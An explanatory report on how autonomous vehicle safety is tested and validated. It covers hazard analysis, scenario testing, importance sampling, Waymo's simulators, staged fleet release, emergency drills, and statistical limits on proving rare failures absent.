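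There is no accepted way to tell when a list of hazards is complete. Stolte and colleagues mention one rule of thumb, which is to have experts challenge every scenario and to stop when nobody finds one that requires a new safety goal. A more quantitative option is to borrow a method that biologists use to count animals. If two independent teams find A and B hazards, and C of them are the same, the estimated total is

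total hazards = A × B ÷ C.

If each team finds 20 hazards and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is about 33. The teams have found 28 different hazards, so about five are still missing. But the formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the teams are independent. Engineers with similar training tend to think of the same hazards, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Both teams are also likely to miss the rarest hazards, which matter most in a heavy tail.

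### Learned software and ISO/PAS 8800

Safety engineers traditionally divide a requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can implement each one. This is difficult with machine learning. "Stop for a school bus with its sign extended" is clear to a person, but a neural network processes pixels, and no line of code contains the rule. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe the link between such requirements and what a network does as an open problem. They also found no agreed way to infer the whole vehicle's safety from the accuracy of a learned component, and they call SOTIF "notoriously ambiguous" on machine learning.

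STPA has a similar weakness. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that applied it to systems with learned parts. Only two modelled the development process as well as the car in operation, although a gap in the training data may be the cause of a bad decision. All of them treated the learned component as a single box. Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, that adds data collection, training and the layers of the network to the control structure. In a demonstration on an emergency braking system, it let them model more controls than ordinary STPA. The added detail gives engineers more possible causes to examine, but knowing which layer an error arose in doesn't necessarily tell them how to correct it.

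In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on machine-learned components throughout their life, including the choice of training data, testing and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems as a whole.

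ISO/PAS 8800 gives a team better reason to check whether its data contain enough school buses, floods and people in yellow jackets. It would have helped less with Waymo's school-bus fault, which came from two features interacting rather than from a failure to recognise the bus.

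## What can simulation, scenario tests and staged release find?

A hazard analysis lists dangerous situations, but engineers still have to find out how the car behaves in them. Developers do much of this testing in simulation, check some results on closed tracks and then release the cars in stages, because waiting for each situation to occur on the road would be slow and would expose other people to the failures.

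### From a sentence to a test

In scenario-based testing, engineers choose situations and vary them instead of counting miles. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes scenarios at three levels of detail. The table uses the paper's example, with invented numbers in the last row.

| Level | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve | Experts discuss the hazards |
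| Logical | Ranges for the lane width, the curve radius and both positions, with the truck always ahead | Engineers write measurable requirements |
| Concrete | A lane 3.5 metres wide, a radius of 600 metres and a gap of 40 metres | A simulator or a test track runs it |

A concrete scenario becomes a test only when engineers add the behaviour they expect from the car. According to *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026), the scheme of scenario levels comes from PEGASUS, a German research project, and now has a fourth, "abstract" level between the first two.

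Experts write some scenarios, often from a hazard analysis. Others come from driving logs. For *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), researchers searched recorded motorway traffic for situations that match the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains how engineers can assign each recorded situation to an existing logical scenario, or create a new one if none fits. Crash records, a third source, contain many dangerous situations, but they mostly describe mistakes by human drivers, not software.

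### What a coverage figure means

A developer that claims its tests cover 95 percent has to say what the percentage refers to. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes coverage of scenarios, of situations inside and outside the car, and of written requirements. A test programme can score well on one of these and badly on another.

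Engineers can't test every combination of parameter values. Ten parameters with five values each give 9.8 million concrete scenarios, so they pick representative and extreme values and combine them in relatively few tests. About 45 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they cover at most 36 percent of the three-way combinations. The school-bus fault involved a three-way combination, so tests chosen to cover pairs could easily have missed it.

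Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that choosing values systematically does not by itself measure coverage meaningfully. They also think no one can write a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles. A coverage figure is therefore the share of the developer's own list that the tests cover. If tow trucks aren't on the list, the tests can reach 100 percent without one, and the towed pickup stays among SOTIF's unknown hazardous scenarios.

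### Making rare crashes common

Scenario tests can show that a car fails in a given situation, but a developer also wants to know how often it would crash in ordinary traffic. The obvious method is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. With n runs and a crash probability of p, the expected count is n × p, and for rare crashes the typical error is

relative error ≈ 1 ÷ √(n × p).

An error of 10 percent therefore takes about 100 crashes. If the probability is one in a million, that means 100 million runs.

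Importance sampling gets the same precision from far fewer runs. Engineers make the dangerous event more common in the simulation, then correct the result for having done so. Suppose a car crashes only after another driver cuts in sharply, that such a cut-in happens in one run in 100,000, and that the car crashes in a tenth of those cases. The crash probability is then one in a million. Now the engineers force the cut-in to happen in every run and count each crash as only 1/100,000 of a crash:

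estimate = crashes ÷ runs × 1/100,000.

The engineers do 900 runs instead of 100 million. They expect 90 crashes in those runs, which gives an estimate of one in a million. The typical error in that count is about nine crashes, or 10 percent.

The factor of 1/100,000 is a correction weight, equal to a run's probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the biased simulation. It is constant here because every run contains the same kind of cut-in. In realistic traffic the weights vary between runs, so the method needs more of them.

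The method can find a crash only if the model can produce it. If the simulated city has no tow trucks, biasing the simulation will not produce a crash with one. The biased simulation must also be able to produce every crash that the ordinary one can. If every run forced a cut-in, the simulation would miss crashes that happen without one.

The simulated frequencies also have to be right. If drivers really cut in like this once in 10,000 runs, the true crash probability is ten times the estimate, and a million more runs won't correct the error.

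### The dense reinforcement learning study

In the cut-in example, the engineers knew in advance which event to force. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose the events. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results, but crashes are so rare that the network learned nothing from almost all of the simulated driving. The researchers therefore discarded the moments when no crash was near, which in one comparison removed 99.3 percent of the time steps.

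The trained network controlled the traffic around the car under test. The other vehicles drove normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them made a dangerous move with a probability the network had learned. The researchers weighted the resulting crashes as in importance sampling, and ran each test until they knew the crash rate to within 30 percent.

| Setting | Runs needed in ordinary traffic | Runs needed with the trained traffic | Speed-up |
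|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The car crashed in 0.32 percent of the biased runs on the simulated highway. With constant weights, about 9,300 runs would have given the same precision, so the variation in the weights made the test roughly ten times longer, though it was still far shorter than an unbiased test would have been.

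For the track tests, the researchers ran a Lincoln with open-source driving software in virtual traffic at the American Center for Mobility and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. This tests a real vehicle's controls without putting other drivers at risk, though a virtual truck can't test everything a real one would.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the results of the ordinary simulation. That simulation was a model built from driving data, and it mainly varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road. It did not include floods, construction zones or police hand signals, so the speed-up would not have helped Waymo find its faults in handling them. The researchers think they could add conditions such as weather if they had enough data.

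Other papers have built on the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses it to create adaptive test environments, which could help when different cars have different weaknesses. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) lists it among the methods that actively expose failures, and proposes also guiding the search with maps of risk around the car.

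### Waymo's simulated crashes

Waymo runs simulated deployments and measures how often the cars crash, complete their trips and obey the rules of the road, according to its 2020 paper *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. The company uses closed-course tests to check that the simulated car behaves like the real one.

Simulation can also estimate whether a car would have crashed if its test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that the company's simulations showed no contact in more than 99.9 percent of such cases. The result depends on Waymo's models of how other people would have reacted. If real drivers brake later than the simulated ones, the true share of cases without contact is lower.

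Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. Such a study can show that the software would have avoided crashes that people had, but it cannot include crashes that only the software would cause.

Other tests compare the software with a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the road when the conflict begins. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo compares the two on all collisions and on those that cause injury. The model driver's response time depends on how gradually the danger builds, and Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening that time. The choice of response time matters because a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 metres in half a second.

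An attentive driver is a higher standard than an average one, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. But the tests cover only conflicts that someone else starts. A car could pass all of them and still create a danger itself, for example by driving past a stopped school bus.

### Simulators that generate unseen scenes

Some simulators rebuild a recorded drive in three dimensions. The images degrade when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because the sensors never captured the rest of the street. A learned world model is a neural network that generates the surroundings as the car drives, so engineers can send the car down a different route or invent the whole scene.

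Waymo (2026) introduced such a simulator in February, built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. The simulator produces camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and traffic, describe a scene in words, or turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac. The company expects the simulator to help it expand into more markets, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

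A world model greatly widens the range of situations that engineers can simulate, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Nobody knows how often a generated elephant should appear, for example, so engineers can't calculate a correction weight for it. World models are therefore better at finding failures than at estimating how often they will happen.

Engineers also have difficulty checking whether the car would behave the same way on a real road. They can simulate a scene that the fleet has already encountered and compare the results, but that is weak evidence about scenes it has never encountered. Waymo calls its simulations highly realistic but gives no figures for how closely they match real driving. Sameer Kher, who develops simulations of industrial equipment at the software company Synopsys, told Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that he thinks a virtual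 model should rest on physics that people can explain. A large learned model doesn't meet that standard. Comparing several independent simulators could help, and *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, gives this as one reason to have more than one company in the market.

About ten weeks after Waymo published a clip of a flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars drove into the flood in San Antonio. The clip doesn't show that Waymo had tested its software on floods, and a cul-de-sac is very different from a 40 mph road. But even a perfectly realistic test would have caught the fault only if the engineers had required the car to stop, not just slow down.

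### Releasing the cars in stages

Developers usually put a new service on the road step by step. The stages vary between companies, but a typical sequence looks like this.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Test drivers on board | Errors in perception and driving | What would have happened without the driver |
| Employees as passengers, no driver | Trouble with pickups, remote assistance and stranded cars | How impatient, drunk or hostile people behave |
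| Limited public service | Misuse, complaints and encounters with emergency crews | Effects of a large fleet |
| New cities | Local weather, road layouts and habits | Effects of a large fleet in that city |

California builds some of these stages into its permits. *Regulating Robotaxis* explains that the DMV issues separate permits for testing and deployment, and can consider a company's testing record before allowing deployment. The Public Utilities Commission lets a robotaxi company carry paying passengers only if the company has the DMV's deployment permit. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) lists the commission's own stages as a pilot with drivers, a pilot without drivers and a deployment programme.

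Regulators can also reverse a staged release. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, Cruise's cars caused disruption in San Francisco within days of the company winning approval to expand in August 2023, and the DMV then got Cruise to halve its fleet.

A release stage with few cars is good for finding faults in individual cars, given enough miles, but much worse for finding problems that arise when many cars operate together. At the request rate in the earlier blackout example, 100 cars would keep 10 remote agents busy, so a company with 20 on duty might conclude that it was prepared. But 1,000 cars would need 100 agents. San Francisco had about 1,000 Waymo cars when its power went out, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

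Cars also get in each other's way more often as the fleet grows. If 100 cars are placed at random among 1,000 junctions, about five pairs of cars share a junction. With 1,000 cars, about 500 pairs do. Running the small fleet ten times as long would produce more of these pairs in total, but still only about five at any moment.

A company can test its help desk for a fleet of 1,000 cars before putting that many on the street. It could record the requests from 100 cars and replay them to its agents at ten times the rate. It could also simulate the whole fleet in a district where every traffic signal has failed, and watch where the queues form. Both tests would show whether the company has nearly enough agents, though neither would reproduce how confused drivers behave around the stopped cars. The company could then enlarge the fleet in steps, repeating the tests before each one.

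### Rehearsing an emergency

Two months before the blackout, the research organisation MITRE published *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), which includes advice on running the operations centres that support driverless fleets. Three of its recommendations were relevant in the blackout. It recommends training staff for several incidents at once, because a combination may need a different response from each incident alone. It also advises companies to rank incidents by seriousness rather than by order of arrival, and to plan for losing a site.

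The cheapest exercise is a tabletop one, in which staff talk through an invented emergency. Rudin and colleagues consider it useful for qualitative lessons but not for measurement. Staff might discover that nobody knows who can suspend the service, but they wouldn't learn how long a firefighter would wait on the hotline.

Koopman wants San Francisco to hold a full emergency rehearsal with real robotaxis. American airports must hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years. He thinks only a trial run can show whether the planners have overlooked something, such as a wrong phone number or a hospital missing from the list. He also points out that if 98 percent of 1,000 robotaxis handle an emergency correctly, 20 still don't.

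A rehearsal could test California's new two-minute rule for ordering cars out of an area. The city could send a notice, record when the order reached the cars and when the last one left, and have dispatchers ring the hotline at the same time. Rudin and colleagues propose suitable metrics, including how long a company takes to set up an avoidance area and to respond to a stopped car. But a drill with 30 cars on a quiet Sunday morning would have the same weakness as a small release stage. Rob Rhoads, a retired firefighter who helped plan a large drill at a shopping mall, told Yoshida that a drill has to be realistic and that its organisers must decide whether to teach skills or find weaknesses.

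Koopman also wants regulators to demand proof that companies could cope with an earthquake, according to Roy. In a paper he co-wrote two months before the blackout, Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, similarly argued that officials shouldn't wait for an emergency to find out whether robotaxi companies can meet their obligations, Smart Cities Dive reported.

Some joint planning has begun. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the city's supervisors asked Waymo and city agencies to work with it on emergency protocols, using a federal street-safety grant. NACTO's *Building a framework for problem solving*, a guide for city officials, recommends working groups in which cities and robotaxi companies try to anticipate operational problems together.

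Outsiders could judge a drill only if the company published the number of cars, the number of agents on duty and the longest waits. Waymo has published some of its simulation methods and results, but not the length of the stoppages in the real blackout. Regulators would probably have to make publication a condition of the permit.

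## Why can testing not prove that rare failures are absent?

Simulation with importance sampling can estimate a failure rate quickly, but the estimate depends on the simulated traffic. An independent check is to drive real cars on real roads and count failures, but for rare failures this takes more miles than a test fleet can drive. Every software update also makes the earlier miles less informative.

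### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a failure in every mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

When r × n equals 3, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. A car that fails more often than 3/n would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of finishing n clean miles. So if a car does finish them, its developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that

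failure rate ≤ 3 ÷ n.

When a car completes a test without a failure, statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, by dividing three by the number of miles driven. After 3 million miles without a failure, for example, a developer can claim at most one failure per million miles. The confidence level means that a car with a higher failure rate would fail during such a test at least 95 percent of the time, not that this particular car has a 95 percent chance of being good enough.

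*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the calculation is

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the result would hold only if no one died. The benchmark includes motorcycles, which have about 23 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock point out that excluding them would lower the human rate and raise the number of miles needed.

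Many fleets that are safer than human drivers would also fail the test. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have a 55 percent chance of passing with no deaths. A fleet with half the human rate would have a 22 percent chance.

The formula treats every mile as a separate trial, which suits ordinary crashes much better than correlated failures. For a failure that only a city-wide power cut can cause, the number of trials is the number of power cuts. If a fleet has been through three power cuts without failing, engineers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails in at most 63 percent of them (1 − 0.05^(1/3)), no matter how many miles it has driven in between.

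### Measuring a rate and proving an improvement

A clean record of 275 million miles would show only that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its failure rate accurately, or to show that it is safer than human drivers. The figures below use 95 percent confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
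|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of an estimated death rate depends on the number of deaths observed. To estimate the rate to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

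For the last claim, Kalra and Paddock first calculate a distance of 5 billion miles. But if a fleet really is 20 percent safer, a test of that length has only an even chance of proving it. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes 11 billion miles. If the fleet were only 5 percent safer, the same chance would take 215 billion miles.

Even these numbers are underestimates, because they are based on the assumption that the human rate is known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and many injuries and crashes are never reported to police. A fleet of 20,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, could cover 11 billion miles in about 11 years. By then the robotaxis would long have been in public service, so the result would come too late to help decide whether to allow them on the road.

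### Adding what engineers already believe

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined the same problem in systems such as flight controls, which should fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a thousand copies would have to run for 342 years without a failure to support the claim that a system meets that standard. They also rejected the popular alternative of running several independently written programs together and multiplying their failure probabilities, because confirming that the programs fail independently would require about as much testing.

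Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior opinion and updates it with evidence. If the assessor initially favours no failure rate over any other, then after n clean miles

chance that the next m miles are also clean = n ÷ (n + m).

After 10 million miles without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 10 million will also be free of failures. An assessor who wants to claim a much higher chance needs strong confidence from another source, such as the design of the system. Butler and Finelli consider what testing alone can show, but with this argument we can also work out how confident the assessor must be beforehand.

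*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) makes use of such beliefs in a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, for instance that they are 90 percent sure the car has at most a hundredth of the human death rate. Many complete prior opinions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. With no deaths in the test, this is the opinion that puts the other 10 percent on a car only just worse than human drivers, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a good one. The result is

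odds that the car is good = prior odds × e^((p − ε) × n),

where p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. A confidence of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 9 to 1 needs the clean miles to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million. One who starts with only 10 percent confidence, or 1 to 9, needs the odds to rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million lies in between. The difference of about 400 million miles comes entirely from what the assessor believed before the test.

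Zhao and colleagues suggest that high prior confidence could come from backup systems simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. This is reasonable for a failed sensor, but a backup helps only if something triggers it. When a Waymo car wrongly moved to clear the way for a school bus, there was no obvious trigger for a safe stop. It seems hard to defend 90 percent confidence in a hundredfold improvement against such failures.

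Strong prior confidence in a car's safety also increases the mileage needed once people die. Suppose a fleet has had 43 deaths and its developer wants to claim a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers. A Bayesian calculation with a flat prior requires 6.4 billion miles, while the conservative method with 90 percent prior confidence requires 79 billion. The difference arises because the assessor was confident that the car would have only one death in about 9 billion miles, and each death is strong evidence against that belief.

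A Bayesian calculation can also go wrong because of poor records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows the car's planned move or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", the assessor doesn't know how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can end up dangerously optimistic. Sorting the failures is difficult too, because when a car has braked safely, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether it needed to brake.

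Salako and Muhammad also describe work by Bishop and colleagues on a more modest goal. An operator uses the clean miles so far to decide how much further the fleet may drive before the next review, instead of proving a lifetime failure rate before release. With Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 10 million clean miles give a 91 percent chance that the next million will be clean too. If the operator lets the fleet drive 90 million miles before the next review, the chance that all of them will be clean is 10 percent. This approach limits the risk at each stage, but the public still bears some of it while the evidence accumulates.

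### What an update does to the count

These calculations assume that the car stays the same. Waymo's school-bus fault arrived with a software release in August 2025, so clean miles on earlier versions could not rule it out. The strictest approach is to count only the miles driven on the current version. Suppose a fleet drives 225 million miles a year and gets a new version every month. Each version then covers about 19 million miles, and the rule of three supports a claim that the death rate is at most 16 per 100 million miles, roughly 15 times the human rate.

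To count an old version's miles as evidence for a new version, a developer has to assume something about how the two compare. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effects of different assumptions. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 percent confidence that it is no worse than human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old | Further clean miles needed |
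|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1 percent requires 19 million miles of testing. At 80 percent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the assessor now has extra evidence. This is because the old version started with 90 percent confidence in its own design, while the new one has only a looser claim to be as good as its predecessor. The assessor should use any equally good reasons to trust the new design directly.

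A longer record for the old version doesn't always help either. The more miles it drives without a failure, the more likely it is that the old version was almost perfect. In the least favourable case, this also makes it more likely that the update made things worse. Beyond a certain point, more miles from the old version therefore increase the number needed from the new one.

The same reasoning applies when a fleet enters a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car that has handled 200 test scenarios in the new setting without failing. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in the car from 84 to about 90 percent. More scenarios from the old setting add very little after that, because the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the two settings are comparable, and more driving in the old one can't resolve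 it.

A developer can gather evidence that an update is harmless by running the new version through old scenarios and recorded drives. These tests can justify high confidence in a small change, such as a new map label. They provide weaker evidence for a new prediction method, which may change the car's behaviour in situations that nobody thought to test.

### Ten kinds of surprise, or a hundred thousand

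Developers also update the software to fix the failures they find, so a car should improve as it drives. The improvement depends on how many different kinds of failure there are. Koopman compares the problem to studying a million tickets from Powerball, an American lottery. The sample probably contains no prize of $1 million or more, so anyone who learned about the lottery from those tickets would miss its most important outcomes. Severe crashes are also rare and important, and Koopman expects them to come from a heavy tail of causes, meaning many different causes that are each rare.

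Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles in each of two worlds. World A has 10 kinds of surprise and World B has 100,000, and within each world every kind is equally rare. In both, engineers fix each kind perfectly the first time it occurs. The table shows what happens over 100 million test miles.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 10 million miles | 100 billion miles |
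| Expected occurrences of each kind in the test | 10 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a given kind never occurs | e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.005% | e^(−0.001) ≈ 99.9% |
| Surprises per million miles before the test | 1 | 1 |
| Surprises per million miles after the test | 0.00005 | 0.999 |

The engineers in World B have repaired about 100 kinds of failure, ten times as many as those in World A, but their car is hardly any safer. They would need to drive 230 billion miles to remove 90 percent of the risk, which would take 4,500 cars about a thousand years. They might not realise this for some time, because the two worlds look alike at first. In the first 3 million miles, engineers expect to find 2.6 kinds of failure in World A and 3 in World B.

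Real streets are probably a mixture. If half of the risk came from 10 kinds and half from 100,000, the first 100 million miles would cut the rate of surprises by half, and the next 100 million would cut it by less than 1 percent. An engineer who extended the early trend would greatly overestimate the later improvement. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted this kind of trend to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the software. The paper recommends using the models to help plan tests, but in their 2020 paper Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions directly on such extrapolations.

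The example is too optimistic in assuming that repairs work perfectly, since Waymo's repairs for school buses and freeway closures did not. It also treats every kind of failure as unrelated to the rest, which makes it too pessimistic. Koopman thinks developers don't need to catch every edge case, only enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. He expects that to take at least a decade, if they can do it at all.

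### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Engineers can estimate which kind of world they are in from the failures they have already found. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once:

rate of new kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ miles driven.

If most kinds of failure found in testing have turned up repeatedly, few are probably left to find, but there are probably many more if nearly every kind has been seen only once.

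The formula follows from the same probabilities as the rule of three. A kind of failure with rate r occurs exactly once in n miles with probability rn × e^(−rn). Dividing by n gives r × e^(−rn), which is its rate multiplied by the chance that it has not occurred in those miles. Summing this over all kinds gives the expected rate of failures of kinds that are still unknown.

In World B, the number of kinds seen exactly once in 100 million miles would be about

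100,000 × 0.001 × e^(−0.001) ≈ 99.9.

Dividing the count by 100 million miles gives 0.999 new kinds per million miles, which matches the true remaining rate. In practice the count would vary by about 10 either way, so the estimate would be accurate to within roughly 10 percent. In World A nearly every kind would have occurred several times, so the estimate would be close to zero.

Repairs complicate the count because each kind of failure stops once engineers fix it, so every kind appears to have occurred only once. In World A, the formula would then give 10 ÷ 100 million, or 0.1 new kinds per million miles, which is about 2,000 times too high. The engineers therefore have to count how often the cars meet each dangerous situation, including times when the repaired software handles it well. They could run the old software on the recorded drives to find where it would have failed.

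Engineers also have to decide what counts as one kind of failure. The six closed ramps that Waymo's cars passed in Phoenix in April 2026 could be one kind or six, and the row of cones in the Bay Area a month later could be a new kind or the same one. If engineers treat every incident as unique, the estimate is the total failure rate. If they group all the incidents as "construction", there seem to be no undiscovered kinds left. A sensible rule is to count two incidents as the same kind only if one repair would have prevented both.

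Even a careful estimate applies only to the conditions in which the cars have driven, and it does not measure how severe unseen failures will be.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events make driverless vehicles hard to train as well as test. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem. A training program adjusts a neural network in many small steps. At each step, it takes a batch of examples and averages the changes that would improve the network's performance on them. Uneventful driving provides almost no information about avoiding crashes, but each uneventful example still adds random noise to the average.

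Liu and Feng calculate that if one example in a million is dangerous, the variance of the average adjustment is at least a million times what it would be if the program ignored the safe examples. Doubling the data halves the variance, so training on all the examples takes about a million times as many to get an equally reliable adjustment. The result assumes that safe examples contribute nothing on average and that individual adjustments are about as large for safe examples as for dangerous ones. Liu and Feng think the second assumption is roughly true early in training, when the network is still close to random.

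The problem gets worse as cars improve, because a better car gets into fewer dangerous situations and so has fewer to learn from. Existing methods for unbalanced data can usually handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but Liu and Feng put the ratio of ordinary to dangerous driving situations at more than a million to 1.

Liu and Feng also say that the real difficulty is rarity and that the shape of the tail isn't essential. Koopman puts more weight on the tail, but the two views concern different questions. Worlds A and B start with the same failure rate, so measuring it takes equally long in both, as Liu and Feng's argument implies. But repairs work quickly in World A and hardly at all in World B, because World B has many more kinds of failure.

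The direct remedy is to train mainly on dangerous examples, as the dense reinforcement learning study did by discarding uneventful moments, but someone first has to identify those examples. A preprint of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) warns that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Tesla has proposed finding useful cases by comparing its software's decisions with those of human drivers, but Liu and Feng found no published details of how well this works. They also suggest making dangerous situations less common, for example with more defensive driving or with roadside sensors that detect what the car can't. However, the extra sensor data takes time to transmit and combine, and Liu and Feng note that it can make decisions worse in an emergency.

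### Can other evidence arrive sooner?

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths in Kalra and Paddock's figures. In less than a year, a large fleet can drive the 161 million miles needed to show 20 percent fewer injuries. Counting injuries is the best way to reduce the number of test miles needed, and it works well for questions about injuries. Using injuries to predict deaths also requires assuming that the ratio between them is the same for software as for people.

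Suppose driverless cars cut both injuries and deaths by 80 percent, to 15.4 and 0.22 per 100 million miles, and then a rare fault starts killing one more person every 200 million miles. Deaths more than triple, to 0.72, while injuries rise only to 15.9, if each death also counts as an injury. Over 200 million miles, the expected number of injuries rises from about 31 to 32, and chance alone moves that count by five or six. A good injury record is evidence of safer everyday driving, but a fault like this one could easily go unnoticed in it.

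Near misses are even more common. Engineers can measure how close a car came to crashing instead of recording only whether it crashed. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the minimum time to collision, where time to collision is the time left before impact if nobody changes course or speed. With a continuous measure, engineers also don't have to label every action as correct or incorrect. The paper gives the example of a car that runs a red light, harming nobody, to escape an out-of-control truck behind it.

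Extreme-value methods, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from shorter records, can estimate how often a car will crash from how often it nearly does. Suppose a car comes within 2 seconds of a collision once per 1,000 miles, within 1.5 seconds once per 10,000, and within 1 second once per 100,000. Each half second closer is ten times rarer, so extending the pattern to zero seconds suggests a collision about once per 10 million miles. An engineer could make this estimate after a million miles, probably before any crash had occurred.

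Predicting crashes from near misses works if crashes are worse versions of the same events, as they may well be when cars follow each other too closely, but it fails if crashes have a different cause. A car that misjudges the path of a towed pickup may drive smoothly until it hits the pickup, and its earlier near misses with ordinary trucks would not have predicted the crash. A car that passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing may not produce a near miss to record. Engineers need a separate measure for such cases, like violations per stopped bus.

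Finally, one fix may deal with many similar situations. Human drivers learn in less than a hundred hours, as Liu and Feng note, without seeing every possible obstacle in the road. Liu and Feng hope that large models trained on language and images will give cars more of this ability to generalize, though such models sometimes report things that aren't there.

If it works, the benefit could be very large. Suppose the 100,000 kinds in World B belong to 100 families, and repairing one member repairs the whole family. Each family then causes a surprise once per 100 million miles. After 100 million miles, 37 percent of the risk remains instead of 99.9 percent, and after 300 million miles, 5 percent remains. With 10 families, World B would be as easy to repair as World A.

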